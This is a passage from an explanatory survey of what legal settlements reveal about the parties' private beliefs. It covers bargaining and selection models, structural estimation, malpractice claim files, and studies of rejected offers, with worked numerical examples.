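The side with private information tends to settle its weak cases and take the stronger ones to trial. In the first example, where only the firm knows p, plaintiffs win 40% of trials. Suppose instead that only the plaintiff knew p and the firm made the offer, with the same disputes and costs. The firm would offer 10, plaintiffs with p below 0.2 would accept, and the rest would win 60% of trials.

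Changing the mix of disputes moves the win rate further. Suppose the firm is again the informed side, but p runs only from 0.1 to 0.4. The plaintiff demands 30 and wins 15% of the trials that follow, although the firms that settle have an average p of 0.3. If p runs from 0.7 to 1, she demands 90 and wins 75%. Steven Shavell established in 1996 that, with private information, plaintiffs may win with virtually any probability, as summarized in Seabury and Talley's *Private Information, Self-Serving Biases, and Optimal Settlement Mechanisms* (2003). Priest and Klein's 50% therefore has no special status here. Hylton predicts that when defendants are the informed side, plaintiffs should generally win less than half of trials, because careless firms settle more often than careful ones. Plaintiffs do win less than half in malpractice, product liability and employment discrimination cases.

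The assumption that one side knows everything about p and the other knows nothing is extreme. In *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018) give each side its own imperfect view of the same facts, as Priest and Klein did. Unlike Priest and Klein, they have the two sides bargain strategically and learn from each other's offers.

Close cases still tend to go to trial, but plaintiffs don't necessarily win half of them. If the plaintiff makes the only offer, she settles nearly all the cases she would lose and wins more than half of the rest at trial. If the firm makes the only offer, plaintiffs win less than half of the cases that go to trial. When both sides make offers at the same time, several outcomes are possible, including a 50% win rate if the sides have equal costs and bargain equally hard.

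The payment also reveals something different in this model. When the plaintiff makes the offer, plaintiffs with weak evidence all demand the same low amount, which every firm would accept. Above a certain level of confidence, the demand jumps and then rises with the strength of the evidence. A large settlement therefore reveals what the plaintiff believed, while the firm's acceptance shows only that its own estimate was high enough to make the price worth paying.

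### Early deals and last-minute deals

*The Dynamics of Pretrial Negotiation* (Spier, 1992) models a plaintiff who can keep making demands until the trial date, when only the firm knows what a trial would cost it. Many cases settle just before trial, when refusing means paying for the trial itself. If each round of talks also costs money, a second group of cases settles at the start, and a graph of settlements over time is U-shaped. Some cases still go to trial.

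An invented example shows what the settlement date might reveal about the firm. The award is still 100, the trial costs are still 10, and p is still evenly spread. The plaintiff makes one demand at the start and another just before trial, and each side spends 5 in the months between. One time in four, the late talks collapse for unrelated reasons and the case goes to trial.

The plaintiff first demands 85, and firms whose chance of losing, p, is above 0.85 pay it. Later she demands 75, and firms with p between 0.65 and 0.85 accept. The firms with the worst cases settle first because they have the most to lose if the late talks fail. The floor formula, applied to the costs that each deal still saves, gives 65% for the late payment and 70% for the early one, well below the early payers' real minimum of 85%.

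The sorting depends entirely on the risk that late talks fail. If they never failed, the plaintiff would ask for 85 at the start and 80 at the end. A firm that intended to settle would spend 85 in total either way, and an observer could not infer its p from the date. One would also expect a firm with a strong defense to settle a nuisance suit early, before the legal bills arrive. So an early payment points to high private risk only when it is large compared with the plausible award.

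The U shape does not show that either side had private information, because *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) gets the same shape from a model without any. In the model, both sides are too confident, and each expects that decisive evidence may arrive and prove it right. Suppose a month's delay costs them 1 in total, the evidence has a 10% chance of arriving in any month, and the award is 100. If their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by 15 points, they think waiting another month is worth 0.1 × 0.15 × 100, or 1.5, so they wait. On the last day there is no time left for evidence to arrive, and a trial would cost them 20 in total, more than the 15 by which they disagree about its value, so they settle. With a gap of 5 points, waiting is worth only 0.5, so they settle at once. With a gap of more than 20 points, they go to trial.

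Vasserman and Yildiz cite a 1983 Arizona study in which 70% of civil cases settled within 30 days of the trial date, and 13% on the date itself. Either theory can explain this, but settlements just before trial may also simply reflect the date the court picked. Findings differ on how the chance of a pending case settling changes over time. One study found that it rises at an increasing rate, and another found that it falls slightly.

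### Deals that follow a ruling

In Vasserman and Yildiz's model, the parties settle as soon as the decisive evidence arrives, because they then have nothing left to disagree about. If the news is a public ruling, an outsider should compare the payment with the claim's value after the ruling. But some rulings make a deal less likely. Daughety and Reinganum describe work by Thomas Jeitschko and Byung-Cheol Kim on preliminary injunctions, which are orders that stop the defendant's conduct until trial. A plaintiff who wins one becomes more optimistic and may settle less readily, while one who loses becomes easier to satisfy.

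The prospect of a ruling can change a settlement. Filing suit gives a plaintiff something like a stock option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. She can pay for the next stage if the news is good and drop the case if it is bad. *The Unexpected Value of Litigation* (Grundfest and Huang, 2006) models this for two sides that have the same information and are indifferent to risk.

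In the main example, the expected judgment is 100, and each side would spend 35 before a key ruling and 35 after it. The ruling is equally likely to make the case worth 400 to the plaintiff or to leave her owing 200. The case settles for 400 if the ruling is good for her, and she drops it and pays nothing if the ruling is bad. The two sides therefore settle at the start for the average, 200. An outsider who assumed that the settlement equaled the expected judgment would think the claim was twice as strong as both parties did.

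That doubling relies on an unusual possibility, that the plaintiff ends up owing money, though Grundfest and Huang point out that other distributions of outcomes don't require it. More uncertainty can also lower the settlement. If the two possible values are both 100, the case settles for 100. Once they spread to just beyond 165 and 35, the plaintiff would abandon the case after a bad ruling, because she won't spend 35 to collect less than 35. The firm would pay her nothing in that case, so the settlement drops abruptly to about 82.5. It rises again as the spread widens.

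The effect is clearest for claims that look too weak to try. Suppose the expected award is 30, and each side would spend 10 on discovery and 35 on the rest of the case. If discovery can't change the expected award, the plaintiff would drop the suit rather than spend 35 to collect 30, and the firm pays nothing. Now suppose discovery has a 10% chance of turning up a document that guarantees an award of 300, and that the claim is worthless without it. The expected award is still 30, but spending 10 for a one-in-ten chance at 300 is worthwhile, so the case settles for 30.

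This calculation assumes that the firm knows no more about its files than the plaintiff does. If the firm had already searched them, the same payment would reveal much more. A firm with clean files would pay at most 10, the cost of letting the plaintiff look. Unless the firm had some other reason to avoid discovery, such as trade secrets, a payment of 30 would suggest that it had found the document. An early settlement reveals the most about a hidden hazard when the firm has already searched its files, but an outsider can draw this inference only by estimating what discovery would have cost.

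Long delays can add to the option's value. In the newer multistage model in Grenadier and Grenadier's *The Valuation of a Dynamic Litigation Process*, court delays may encourage more lawsuits even though the delays raise costs.

### Firms that face many similar claims

For a firm with many similar claims, the outcome of the first case affects what it pays to settle the next. Daughety and Reinganum review a model by Yeon-Koo Che and Jong Goo Yi in which a firm faces two plaintiffs in turn. If the first plaintiff wins at trial, the second plaintiff's chance of winning rises. It falls if the first plaintiff loses at trial, and a settlement leaves it unchanged. When the firm's chance of losing is above a certain threshold, the firm raises its first offer to avoid a bad precedent. Below the threshold, it lowers the offer because it would like a trial. Such a firm's payments therefore overstate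 its risk in the cases it fears and understate its risk in the cases it expects to win.

A firm may also want a reputation for fighting. Suppose it could settle a weak claim for 8 or defend it for 10. Defending costs 2 more, but if that discourages one later claimant who would also have received 8, the firm saves 6 overall. A settlement by such a firm is stronger evidence of a serious claim than the same payment from a firm that will never be sued again, because settling weakens the repeat defendant's reputation for fighting.

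A settlement can become a sign of guilt when it may lead to later suits. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Hugh Briggs, Kathleen Huryn and Mark McBride in which the government sues a firm for breaking antitrust law, and private plaintiffs may follow with claims for three times their losses. An offer to settle with the government brings on the private suits, so innocent firms never make one. Some guilty firms do, and then settle the private suits as well, while other guilty firms imitate the innocent and refuse. In Hylton's model, by contrast, careful and careless firms pay the same sum. The results differ because settling costs an innocent firm more when it brings on further suits. When a settlement is cheap and ends the matter, innocent firms will settle too, so it is weak evidence of guilt.

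A firm can also pay the first plaintiff to keep the settlement secret. In Daughety and Reinganum's model of confidentiality, a second victim sues only if she learns that the firm caused her injury. She is most likely to find out after a trial, less likely after an open settlement and least likely after a secret one. Suppose she has a 50% chance of suing after an open settlement and a 10% chance after a secret one, and that her suit would cost the firm 60. The firm would then pay up to 24 more for a secret settlement than for an open one.

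In the model, every firm that might face the second suit will pay something for secrecy, including firms that would probably win. Secrecy makes each deal worth more to the first plaintiff, so she sets her demand at a level that more firms will accept. These additional firms have a lower chance of losing, so the firms that settle secretly are on average less likely to be found liable than those that would have settled openly. This result assumes that the firm can't avoid the second suit in any other way and that the chance of losing is the same in both suits. It covers only the chance of being found liable, not how severe the harm was.

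A potential second plaintiff sometimes strengthens the first one's position. Two victims who sue together can share costs and evidence, so a firm that wants to settle with the first before the second appears has to pay her for giving up that advantage. Her settlement can exceed what her claim would be worth alone.

Secrecy reduces what outsiders learn mainly because it prevents later suits. If the second victim sues, she may go to trial and expose the firm's chance of losing, whether or not the first deal was secret, but there is no trial if she never finds out that she has a claim. In a related model by Daughety and Reinganum, firms make less safe products when they can settle safety claims confidentially. Whether real secret settlements have hidden dangers in this way is an empirical question. In theory, an absence of further suits could mean that the product harmed nobody else, harmed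 people too slightly to be worth suing over, or harmed them seriously without their knowing the cause.

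## Bargaining models fitted to court and claims records

An outsider who sees one settlement has to guess the likely award, both sides' trial costs and the plaintiff's odds of winning. With thousands of similar cases, a researcher can estimate some of these from the pattern of outcomes. This method, called structural estimation, starts with an assumed bargaining model. The researcher guesses values for the unrecorded quantities and works out which disputes would then settle and for how much. A computer adjusts the guesses until the model's predictions match the records as closely as possible.

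Suppose every winning plaintiff gets 100, and 20% of claims settle, each for 90. The researcher assumes that only the firm knows p, its chance of losing, that p is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and that the plaintiff makes one demand. In that model, the share of claims that settle equals the two sides' combined trial costs as a share of the award, so the costs add up to 20. The firm on the borderline between settling and going to trial has a p of 0.8 and would pay up to 80 plus its own trial costs to settle. A settlement of 90 therefore implies that the firm's trial costs are 10 and the plaintiff's are also 10, even though the researcher observes neither.

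The estimated costs depend on the assumed spread of p. If p ran evenly from 0.5 to 1, the same records would imply combined costs of only 10, all of them the plaintiff's. Trial results can distinguish the two assumptions, since plaintiffs would win 40% of trials if p ran from 0 to 1 and 70% if it ran from 0.5 to 1. Either way, the researcher learns how p varies across the group, but can't tell from the fitted model whether a particular settling firm had a p of 0.82 or 0.98, because every settling firm paid 90.

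Danzon and Lillard (1983), in *Settlement Out of Court*, noted that nobody had yet tested the differing-predictions model on individual claims. Using malpractice claims closed in 1974 and 1976, they estimated three amounts that the records don't contain: the most the defendant would offer, the least the plaintiff would accept, and the verdict a trial would have produced.

### Trial rates and win rates

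Court records rarely include settlement amounts, so researchers who use them usually fit their models to the share of cases that reach trial and the share of trials that plaintiffs win. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel 1993) fits Priest and Klein's model to federal cases grouped by judge. The model's three unknowns are where the legal standard lies, how badly the parties predict outcomes, and how unequal their stakes are. One trial rate and one win rate can't determine three unknowns, so the estimates rely on differences among judges.

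Waldfogel found that plaintiffs had more at stake than defendants in contract and property-rights cases, while defendants had more at stake in injury cases. Injury cases also had the least predictable outcomes. If that is right, payments in injury cases tend to overstate the defendant's chance of losing, because the defendant is also paying to avoid harm beyond the award. But the estimate is an average for a very broad class of cases, and other evidence on stakes is weak. Klerman and Lee cite a study by Kessler and colleagues in which plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8% lower where defendants had more at stake, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

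A fitted model will produce figures for stakes and uncertainty even if the model is wrong, so in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (1999), Siegelman and Waldfogel gathered separate evidence on the three unknowns for six types of case and compared it with the model's estimates. The model fitted four types. To explain the other two, they added a fourth unknown, which let plaintiffs be more uncertain than defendants. The results support the model less strongly than if it had fitted all six types without this change. The change also brings the model closer to one based on private information, since a defendant who can predict the outcome better presumably knows something the plaintiff doesn't.

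The two families of model make different predictions about win rates as trials become rare. In Priest and Klein's model, the plaintiff win rate approaches 50% if both sides make similar-sized errors in estimating the odds. If only one side knows the odds, that side should win nearly every remaining trial. In a 1998 article, Waldfogel compared early and late stages of federal litigation and found that win rates moved toward 50%.

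Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, repeated this kind of test on about half a million observations from Taiwan's civil courts. Parties there bargain under very different conditions. They have no broad right to each other's documents, many have no lawyer, and lawyers mostly charge flat fees. Fewer than a quarter of cases settle. The Taiwanese records also include the amount in dispute, which American court data seldom do.

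The results supported the 50% prediction. If one side held all the information, win rates should have moved away from 50% as trials became rarer, but they did not. Chang and Hubbard conclude "very tentatively" that excessive optimism explains failed settlements better than one-sided private information does. Their results don't count against models in which each side knows part of the truth. They also had to treat withdrawn suits as settlements, although some of those plaintiffs had probably given up.

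### Malpractice claims in Florida

Florida's records of malpractice claims include what the defendant paid, so researchers can fit the amounts as well as the outcomes. Sieg (2000), in *Estimating a Bargaining Model with Asymmetric Information*, used them to fit a model with private information in which one side makes a demand, the other accepts or refuses, and a jury decides the case after a refusal. For each set of trial parameter values, Sieg simulated many disputes and compared summary statistics from the simulation with those from the records. Sieg reported that the model reproduced most features of the data, and used it to simulate limits on contingency fees and caps on jury awards.

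Merlo and Tang (2019), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, fitted a differing-predictions model to Florida claims. Their published sample has 6,405 cases from 1984 to 1999, according to Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019). Florida requires the two sides to attend a settlement conference before trial. In the model, the doctor makes one offer there, and the patient accepts anything worth at least as much as waiting for the trial. The doctor therefore offers exactly

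S = d · p_p · J

where p_p is the patient's estimate of the chance of winning, J is the award, and d reduces the award to its value today. The doctor makes the offer only if it is no more than d · p_d · J plus the legal bills it would save, where p_d is the doctor's own estimate of the patient's chance.

Suppose the award would be 100, worth 95 today because of the wait for trial, and the patient expects to win 40% of the time. The doctor offers 38, which is 40% of 95. If a trial would cost the doctor 10, the doctor will pay 38 whenever p_d, the doctor's own estimate of the patient's chance of winning, is above about 29%. So in this model the payment reveals the patient's estimate but sets only a minimum for the doctor's. Merlo and Tang recover doctors' beliefs from the pattern of cases that fail to settle, which requires many cases. This gives a distribution of beliefs among doctors and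 can't identify what any one doctor thought.

The records don't reliably show how long the parties were waiting for trial. Merlo and Tang assumed that cases filed in the same county in the same month faced the same wait, and used the similarities among those cases to make up for the missing dates.

Merlo and Tang's 2016 slides give preliminary estimates from a somewhat different sample of 8,765 cases, filed in 66 county courts between 1978 and 1998:

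| Severity of injury | Patients' average estimate that the patient would win | Doctors' average estimate that the patient would win |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 46% | 42% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 88% | 84% |
| Death | 91% | 88% |

The doctors' estimated chance of losing doubles from the mildest injuries to the most severe, and patients also become more confident. The published article found the same pattern, with the gap between patients and doctors shrinking as injuries became more severe.

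These figures are hard to accept as literal beliefs about the verdict. In their 2015 working paper, Merlo and Tang found that the severity of the injury had no statistically significant effect on whether the court ruled for the patient, though the 2016 slides report some correlation. The parties may have overestimated how much a severe injury would sway a jury, or the severe cases that settled may have been much stronger than those that reached a verdict. The fitted beliefs may also reflect errors in the estimates of potential awards, which the slides base on only 251 cases in which a court awarded money. If settled cases would have brought larger awards than those, the model would overstate patients' confidence to fit the higher payments.

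Fear of risk can also look like pessimism. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, points out that someone who dislikes risk and judges the odds correctly may accept the same settlement as someone who is indifferent to risk but too pessimistic. In the earlier example, the owners of a small firm put their chance of losing at 10% but would pay up to 33 to avoid a trial. A model that assumed they were indifferent to risk would put their estimate at 23%. Dickinson had to measure beliefs and risk preferences separately in a bargaining experiment to tell them apart, and claims records don't allow those separate measurements.

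### Settlement amounts in New York

The New York lawyers' closing statements allow a test that doesn't require estimating the parties' beliefs. In *Maybe There's No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Helland, Klerman and Lee compared 246,540 settlements with 3,849 cases that a court decided. The settlements averaged $89,168, and the decided cases averaged $92,534, counting the 71% of plaintiffs who lost as receiving nothing. Plaintiffs who won received $315,187 on average.

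These figures offer some support, at least for large groups, for the crude method of dividing a payment by the likely award. The average settlement was 28% of the average winning award, and plaintiffs won 29% of the decided cases. The method is still of little use for a single firm. The median settlement was only $12,000, and a few very large cases raise both averages. When Helland and colleagues dropped the largest cases, the two averages moved closer together or farther apart depending on how many they dropped.

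They also compared the distribution of settlements with the distribution of expected judgments, and the two looked similar. Because nobody knows what the losing plaintiffs would have been awarded, they had to assume that plaintiffs had the same 29% chance of winning at every size of claim. Formal tests still rejected that the two distributions were identical, mainly because settlements cluster at round numbers such as $25,000 and $50,000.

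Helland and colleagues built a model to explain why tried cases resemble settled ones, which no standard model predicts. In their model, both sides agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning, but each misjudges the award by a random percentage. A case goes to trial when the plaintiff's estimate is far enough above the firm's. Since the percentage errors don't depend on the size of the claim, large and small claims are equally likely to be tried. With 98.5% of cases settling, the model predicts that the average settlement will exceed the average judgment by at most 1.5%. In the data, the average settlement was about 4% lower than the average judgment, perhaps because firms are the stronger bargainers.

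Other explanations fit the same averages. Large claims might settle more often than small ones, while firms bargain the payments down enough to hide the difference. Or the firm might be better informed in some cases and the plaintiff in others, and the two effects cancel out.

Evidence about the merits of claims points toward selection. Defendants tended to settle the malpractice claims that involved a real error, and the medieval prosecutions show the same pattern. Klerman's original study, *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*, reports that among defendants who had settled, juries found 82% guilty as charged, compared with 37% of those who had not. Klerman and Lee reversed these two rates in their review.

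Many of the medieval records don't show the verdict or whether the case settled, and jurors knew about the settlements and may have treated them as signs of guilt. But Klerman shows that the missing cases would have to differ implausibly from the others to erase the gap. The New York averages don't contradict these findings, because they measure money rather than the merits of the cases. A firm that settles its worst cases at a discount could produce both results.

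### Different models, same records

Sieg assumed private information and Merlo and Tang assumed optimism, yet both could make their models fit claims from the same Florida source. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, showed that this problem of different assumptions fitting similar data is general. Any model of settlement can be reduced to three things: the two sides' beliefs, how likely each pair of beliefs is to lead to trial, and how often plaintiffs win for each pair. Gelbach proved that a flexible version of Priest and Klein's model can match all three for any other model, as long as stakes and costs may vary from case to case.

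The invented claims that settled for 90 show how this can happen. In the original account, the plaintiff had 100 at stake and chose her demand knowing that the firm was better informed. Suppose instead that she assumes a 50% chance of winning every case, without considering what the firm knows, and that a win is worth 200 to her because it would help with her other claims. Her trial costs are still 10, so she will accept no less than 0.5 × 200 − 10, or 90. A firm will pay up to 100p + 10, so again only firms with p above 0.8 settle. If they pay her minimum, every settlement is for 90, 20% of claims settle, and plaintiffs win 40% of the trials. The records would be identical, even though the plaintiff has twice as much at stake and ignores the firm's better information.

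The example leaves the firms' p unchanged, but Dickinson's point about risk shows that two accounts that fit the same payments can also imply different estimates by the firm.

Gelbach's result makes it harder to use win rates as evidence about the law. Klerman and Lee had argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that some inferences from win rates are valid even though the cases that reach trial are a selected group. Under both standard private-information models, and under a wide range of assumptions, a large enough shift in the law toward plaintiffs raises their win rate at trial. In Priest and Klein's model, the win rate stops responding to the law only when the parties predict perfectly, in which case there are no trials. Otherwise, Klerman and Lee found that the effect would be big enough to detect in samples of reasonable size. A change in damages, by contrast, could move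 the win rate up or down.

Gelbach calls this "unduly optimistic." The conditions that Klerman and Lee need are hard to check because models that satisfy them look much like models that don't, so assuming the conditions is little better than assuming that selection is harmless. The fall in discrimination plaintiffs' win rates during recessions is evidence for Klerman and Lee, but it comes from one field, and they know of no other study that tests the point directly. Even if they are right, an outsider could infer from a rising win rate only that claims of that type had become stronger or the law more favorable to plaintiffs, not what a particular settling firm believed.

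Good measures of each side's stakes and costs could in principle show that a model is wrong, but Gelbach finds that they would rarely do so when few cases reach trial. Without them, researchers can make almost any result fit a model. For example, when plaintiffs won 80% of Japanese suits over road deaths, Ramseyer and Nakazato looked for differences in costs and attitudes to risk that would reconcile the figure with Priest and Klein's theory.

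Chang and Hubbard accept Gelbach's criticism and try to limit that freedom. Before testing a model on the Taiwanese data, they assumed that hidden differences in stakes or information could not explain any major mismatch. This made it possible for the model to fail the test, but the result is only as reliable as the assumption, which they could not check with their data.

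## Studies of insurers' files, rejected offers and lawyers' predictions

Malpractice insurers sometimes record their own opinion of a doctor's care when deciding whether to fight or settle a claim. These records give direct evidence of beliefs that a fitted model would have to estimate. A few researchers have compared the recorded opinions with what the insurers later paid.

Their results also bear on the familiar complaint, which the Cato Institute attributes to critics, that insurers fear juries so much that they settle virtually every claim involving a serious injury, whatever its merits. If that were true, a payment would show that the patient was badly hurt but not what the insurer thought of the doctor.

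### How one insurer rated the claims it paid

Mark Taragin and colleagues (1992) studied 8,231 closed claims against New Jersey doctors, all from one doctor-owned insurer. The company first asked the doctor about each claim and marked it indefensible if the doctor admitted a mistake. Otherwise a claims representative read the file and either marked it clearly defensible or passed it to a volunteer doctor, usually from the same specialty. That reviewer talked to the representative, the defense lawyer and the accused doctor, then rated the care as defensible, indefensible or unclear.

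The rating is a good stand-in for a defendant's private view of a claim because the insurer used it to decide whether to offer money. It is a judgment about medicine, though, not the insurer's estimate of its chance of losing. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from the study, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Insurer's rating of the care | Share of all claims | Chance of a payment | Share of paid claims | Share of unpaid claims |
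|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensible | 62% | 21% | 30% | 87% |
| Unclear | 13% | 59% | 18% | 9% |
| Indefensible | 25% | 91% | 52% | 4% |

An outsider who knows only that the insurer paid can use these figures to estimate the probability that it had rated the claim indefensible. A quarter of claims were rated indefensible, so the odds before hearing about the payment are 1 to 3. Patients received money in 91% of those claims and in about 28% of all the others, so payment was 3.3 times as likely when the insurer had rated the claim indefensible. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 1.1 to 1, or a probability of 52%.

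So a payment raises the outsider's estimate of the chance that a claim was indefensible from 25% to about 50%. The result depends on how common indefensible claims are in the field. If they made up only 5% of claims, a payment would raise the estimate from 5% to 15%, and if they made up half, from 50% to 77%.

A claim that closed without payment revealed more about the insurer's rating. The insurer paid nothing on only 9% of the claims it rated indefensible, so an outsider who learns that the patient got nothing should lower the estimated chance of an indefensible rating from 25% to 4%.

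Among claims that were paid, Taragin and colleagues found no significant relation between the amount and the rating. The amount did depend on the injury, with a median of $94,346 when the patient had died and $210,807 for other severe injuries, probably because survivors need years of care. A comparison of patients with similar injuries might have found that indefensible claims cost more, but an outsider who saw only the dollar figure would have learned mostly about the patient's injury.

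These files fit the critics' account poorly. The insurer or a jury awarded payment in 39% of claims over minor injuries and 47% of claims over the most serious ones. That difference is far smaller than the one between claims over defensible care and claims over indefensible care.

Patients received money in a fifth of the claims that the insurer thought defensible, and juries account for only 15% of those payments. Taragin and colleagues suspected that many of the ratings were wrong, because the company made them early and the reviewers may have favored fellow doctors. Robert Yaes, a physician who wrote to the journal, suggested that paying was cheaper than winning in court. The researchers replied that the company could not settle without the doctor's written consent and would not condone token payments. About two-thirds of the payments on defensible claims came before trial, half of those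 before discovery was over. New evidence may have changed the insurer's mind, but an early deal also saves the most in legal bills, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. If Taragin and colleagues were right, the 3.3 understates what a payment reveals about the insurer's opinion on the day it paid.

The figure also comes from a defendant that disliked paying. When a company settles almost everything, a settlement reveals much less about how it rated the claim. If it paid 95% of the claims it thought indefensible and 80% of the rest, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, and a payment would raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the company thought the claim indefensible only from 25% to 28%.

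The ratings predicted jury verdicts less well. Randall Bovbjerg of the Urban Institute, a policy research organization, pointed out in the same exchange of letters that doctors won 79% of the trials their insurer thought they should win and 58% of those it thought they should lose. Few claims rated indefensible went to trial, and those that did may have had some other weakness, such as doubtful proof that the mistake caused the injury. Still, a defendant that knows it was at fault can be right to expect to win at trial.

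### Payments and actual errors

The New Jersey files show what the insurer believed about the doctor's care, which may have been wrong. In *Medical malpractice* (1991), Henry Farber and Michelle White used a direct measure of the quality of care for claims against a single hospital. They found that quality was extremely important in determining whether the hospital was liable. Their data fit a model in which patients know little about what went wrong, sue to find out, and then drop the case or settle it depending on what they learn.

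If most suits work this way, the private-information models overstate how long one side's information stays private. Before trial, the patient learns much of what the hospital knows, so a payment late in the case reflects facts that both sides have seen. A dropped claim is also informative, because the patient's lawyers gave up after looking at the evidence.

Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had doctors from outside the insurance companies review 1,452 closed claims from five insurers in four regions of the United States. The doctors, who were trained for the task, spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file and scored their confidence that a medical error had caused the injury, from 1 (little or no evidence) to 6 (virtually certain). The researchers counted a score of 4 or more as an error.

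By that standard, 63% of the claims that involved an injury also involved an error. Patients received money in 73% of the claims with an error and 28% of those without. The chance of payment rose at every step of the scale:

| Reviewer's confidence that an error caused the injury | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that ended in a payment | 19% | 32% | 52% | 61% | 72% | 84% |

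Payment was about 2.6 times as likely when there had been a real error as when there had not. A payment raises the probability of an error from 63% to 82%, and a claim that closes without payment lowers it to 39%. In New Jersey, by contrast, an unpaid claim was almost proof that the insurer thought the care defensible. The two samples differ too much for a strict comparison, but an outsider can evidently learn more from a payment about the insurer's opinion of the care than about whether an error occurred.

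The reviewers could see how each claim had ended, because the researchers could not practically remove that information from the files. Knowing that the insurer had paid may have made them more likely to find an error, which would make payment look like stronger evidence of error than it is. Reviewers also disagreed fairly often, especially about missed or delayed diagnoses. The true likelihood ratio is probably below 2.6.

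Unlike Taragin and colleagues, Studdert and colleagues found that the size of the payment was related to the merits. Payments averaged $521,560 for claims in which the reviewers found an error and $313,205 for claims in which they found none. The second figure is hard to explain as nuisance value, because defending a claim through a verdict cost insurers an average of $112,968, about a third as much. A few very large payments may account for much of the $313,205 average. But the insurers probably also thought they could lose many of these cases, and the reviewers regarded some as close calls.

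Patients won 43% of the trials in which the reviewers had found an error and 9% of those in which they had not. The 43% is almost the same as the 42% that New Jersey patients won when the insurer had rated the care indefensible. Patients with stronger claims therefore did better at trial, but in both samples they still usually lost, perhaps because defendants had already settled the strongest claims.

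### Offers that one side refused

In the files discussed so far, researchers could compare a payment with someone's opinion, but not with what a jury would have awarded. When the parties reject each other's offers and the case goes to a verdict, researchers can compare the verdict with what each side turned down.

*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) examines 2,054 California civil cases from 2002 to 2005 in which settlement talks failed and a jury, judge or arbitrator decided the outcome. For each case, the researchers recorded the plaintiff's last demand, the defendant's last offer and the award. They counted a "decision error" when a side did no better at trial than it would have by accepting the other side's last proposal. For example, a plaintiff makes an error by turning down $50,000 and then winning $40,000, and a defendant makes one by refusing a $100,000 demand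 and then having to pay $150,000. The Contra Costa County Bar Association reprints the article in its mediation training handout, *A Mediation Skills Workshop*.

| Result | Share of cases | Average last offer | Average last demand | Average award | Average cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's error | 61.2% | $48,700 | $565,800 | $5,700 | $43,100 |
| Defendant's error | 24.3% | $222,400 | $770,900 | $1,910,900 | $1,140,000 |
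| Neither | 14.5% | $191,300 | $918,600 | $467,800 | – |

Going to trial turned out worse than settling far more often for plaintiffs than for defendants, but defendants' mistakes cost about 26 times as much. Earlier studies of California verdicts found a similar difference in how often each side erred. Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud found that plaintiffs erred in 61% and 65% of cases in two samples, and defendants in 25% and 26%. Jeffrey Rachlinski's figures were 56% for plaintiffs and 23% for defendants.

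Two sides that predict perfectly could produce similar rates, so these rates don't by themselves show that both sides predict badly. Suppose the award would be 100 and both sides correctly put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 25%. The firm offers 20, the plaintiff demands 35, and they go to trial. Three times out of four the plaintiff gets nothing, and rejecting the offer counts as an error that cost 20. The rest of the time the firm pays 100, and rejecting the demand counts as an error that cost 65. Because plaintiffs at trial usually win little or nothing and occasionally win a lot, their errors will be frequent and small, while defendants' errors will be rare and large.

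A fairer test is how each side would have done by always accepting the other's last proposal. Weighted by the size of the three groups in the table, the last offer averaged about $112,000, the last demand about $667,000 and the award about $536,000. Plaintiffs who refused the offers gained a great deal on average. Defendants who refused the demands paid about $131,000 less on average than if they had accepted, although their trial expenses must have used up some or all of that saving. The defendants do not seem to have been reckless in refusing what plaintiffs asked, but their own offers averaged only about a fifth of what they ended up paying.

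Such an offer, like a payment, sets only a floor on the firm's estimate of the claim. The firm may have offered less than it was willing to pay, hoping that the plaintiff would come down.

Rachlinski's explanation for the pattern would weaken the other bound, the ceiling that a refused demand puts on the firm's estimate. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. In a settlement, the plaintiff chooses between a sure gain and a gamble, and the defendant between a sure loss and a gamble. A firm that thinks it has an even chance of losing 100 might refuse a demand for 45 because it could end up paying nothing. An outsider who assumed that the firm cared only about the average outcome would wrongly conclude that it put its chance of losing below 45%.

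All of these studies leave out the cases that settled, and Kiser and colleagues warn that their results may have no explanatory value for those cases. Leaving them out can make firms seem to underestimate their risks even when their estimates are right on average. Suppose each claim in a group has a true trial value of 50, and a third of the firms estimate it at 30, a third at 50 and a third at 70. Every plaintiff demands 55, and a trial would cost each firm 10. The firms that estimated 50 or 70 will pay up to 60 or 80, so they settle. Those that estimated 30 will pay no more than 40, so they go to trial, and the studies would include only them.

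In this example, a researcher with only the verdicts would see that every firm in the set had underestimated its risk by 20 and would conclude that firms are badly overconfident. The settled cases are skewed the other way, because a firm is more likely to settle when it has overestimated the danger. The firms that paid 55 estimated the value at 60 on average, which is 10 too high. Even an outsider who could read every settling firm's estimate would think the claims were stronger than they were.

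The sample has other gaps. Lawyers report cases to the verdict service voluntarily, and the researchers had to drop about a quarter of the reported cases because the last offers were missing or disputed, or the case was unsuitable for another reason. They also left out class actions, which account for most of the biggest corporate settlements, because they thought the clients were too remote from the lawyers for the decision to count as shared.

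### How well lawyers predict

A company's estimate of its legal risk usually starts with its lawyers. To test how accurate such estimates are, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked lawyers with a case due for trial in the next 6 to 12 months for the minimum result they would count as a win and the probability of doing at least that well. The lawyers gave each case a code name to protect the client. After the cases ended, the researchers called back and got results for 481 of them, about 70% civil and the rest criminal.

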